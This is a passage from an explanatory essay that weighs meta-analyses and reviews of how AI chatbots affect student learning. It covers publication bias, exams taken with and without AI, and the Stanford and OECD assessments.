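Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues, in *ChatGPT in Education*, criticised the review by Deng and colleagues on similar grounds. They argue that causal claims need a precise description of what students did with ChatGPT, a meaningful comparison group and a valid measure of learning. Deng and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to their critics, but their review did acknowledge that many of the studies had weak baseline controls and simplistic measures of learning.

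### Studies that nobody publishes

A meta-analysis can also mislead if researchers and journals publish mainly successes. Suppose AI really raises scores by 0.2 SD, and many teams test it with 25 students in each group. Each team's estimate has a standard error of about 0.28 SD, so a gain is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.56 SD. If journals accept only significant gains, every published result will be at least about 2.8 times the true effect.

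Statisticians look for signs of this publication bias, such as small studies reporting larger effects than big ones, and estimate the average effect without it. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* corrected Wang and Fan's results for this bias and found no remaining evidence of a benefit.

František Bartoš and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, using 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. Their correction cut the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.196 SD (95% interval 0.000 to 0.323). Because the effects varied so much, a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.5 to +1.9 SD, which makes the average almost useless for predicting what a particular school should expect.

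Even the corrected figure is hard to apply to chatbots. The pool includes studies of older kinds of AI, and adjusting for unpublished studies doesn't correct for tests that students took with AI. The correction could also be too large, because small studies sometimes have larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as closer supervision. Bartoš and colleagues think it plausible that AI helps learning, but consider the existing studies too poor to guide schools.

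Patrick O'Neill examined a sample of meta-analyses on AI in education and concluded that none provided a valid basis for its claims, according to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

### Programming exams with and without AI

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) separated exams taken with AI from exams taken without it. Its analysis of learning pooled ten studies with 1,069 participants, mostly university students, who had learned programming with or without AI. The average effect of AI on exam scores was 0.14 SD (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47).

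The average student taught with AI would rank at about the 43rd percentile of those taught without it at the bottom of this interval, and at about the 68th at the top. The result is therefore compatible with a loss nearly as large as the one from the open chatbot in the Turkish trial, with no effect, or with a substantial gain, so it does not prove that AI makes no difference.

The interval also covers only the average across studies. Maier and colleagues estimated that the true effects in different studies have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If they follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should lie within

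0.14 ± 2 × 0.5, or from −0.86 to +1.14 SD.

Much of this variation came from the exam rules:

| AI during the exam | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | 7 | −0.06 SD | −0.36 to +0.24 |
| Allowed | 3 | +0.76 SD | +0.24 to +1.28 |

This is the invented example with real data. If the studies that allowed AI get a quarter of the weight, the combined average is

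0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × (−0.06) ≈ 0.145 SD,

which is very close to the published 0.14. The small overall gain thus comes entirely from exams in which students still had AI. None of the other features that Maier and colleagues checked, such as the length of the study or the students' level of education, explained the differences between results.

Three studies are very few, and they may differ from the other seven in more than their exam rules. Six of the ten did not assign students at random. Even so, −0.06 is the closest figure in these reviews to an average of unassisted tests alone. It gives no sign of a benefit, but its interval is too wide to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

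### More favourable averages

Contractor and Reyes compared their own result with 24 estimates from 14 other experiments on AI and learning. The average was 0.19 SD (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This is more believable than 0.7 or 0.867, and it suggests that AI helped more often than it harmed in these experiments. But as they point out, many studies in this field test customised tutors, so a student can't tell from this average what to expect from using ChatGPT for homework.

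Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, have started a "living" meta-analysis for mathematics, which they update as new studies appear. Ordinary reviews in this field date quickly. One they mention, published in November 2025, had stopped searching a year earlier and found only three experiments on generative AI in mathematics. The first version of their meta-analysis pooled 15 studies and estimated a gain of 0.31 SD, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.58.

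By September 2026 the estimate had risen to 0.57 SD, with no evidence of publication bias, according to Stanford SCALE, a group that catalogues research on AI in education. This is the most encouraging of the recent averages. The true effect may have grown, because chatbots have become much better at mathematics and teachers may have learned to use them better. Adding studies with weak comparison groups would also raise the average. Telling these explanations apart would require separate averages for unassisted tests and for studies with fair comparisons. The first version had too few studies to compare subgroups.

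### Assessments by Stanford and the OECD

Reviewers can also select the strongest studies and describe what each one found without averaging the results. In March 2026, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* identified only 20 high-quality causal studies in a collection of more than 800 papers. It concluded that AI often improves students' performance while they have it, but the gains can weaken or disappear when they work without it.

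Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the Stanford review in November. They considered 868 newer papers, of which 201 were randomised trials or similar designs and 32 met their standard for strong causal evidence. This brought the total to 52 studies, 42 of them on tools for students. They concluded that AI is more promising when students use it to understand material than when it produces their work, although neither use consistently improves learning.

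Several of the new studies raise doubts about guided tutors. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 gave 199 American college students feedback that either provided the answer and an explanation at once or began with encouragement and hints. Students who got the answer at once scored higher on a later test. They had already worked on the tasks, so the result does not support asking for the answer before trying, but it does suggest that holding back an explanation after a student has tried can waste the student's time. Fütterer and colleagues found that adding prompts about learning strategies to a chatbot did not significantly increase how much 241 German pupils learned.

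Good design can still help. Chung and colleagues gave 770 Taiwanese high school students the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. Students scored 0.15 SD higher on an unassisted exam when the system chose each student's next problem based on how that student was learning than when everyone followed a fixed order. Both groups had the tutor, so the gain came from the choice of problems.

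The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) concludes more firmly that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use, but that outsourcing tasks to AI without such guidance improves performance with "no real learning gains". The claim about outsourcing fits most of the evidence on students who hand over their work. The claim about guided use needs Walker and colleagues' qualification that educational tools do not always outperform general chatbots and that nobody yet knows which features matter most.

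### Unassisted tests after a month or more

Very few studies have tested how students perform without AI a month or more after using it. Walker and colleagues found gains that lasted between three days and a week and concluded that the evidence does not yet show whether AI produces long-term gains.

Of the experiments above, only Barcaui's clearly meets this standard, with a delay of about 45 days. The chess players' retest, weeks after their training, may also qualify. Students in Akgun and Toker's seven-week trial practised with AI throughout, and the Chinese exam records do not separate out students who stopped using it. One or two experiments are too few for a meta-analysis of lasting effects.
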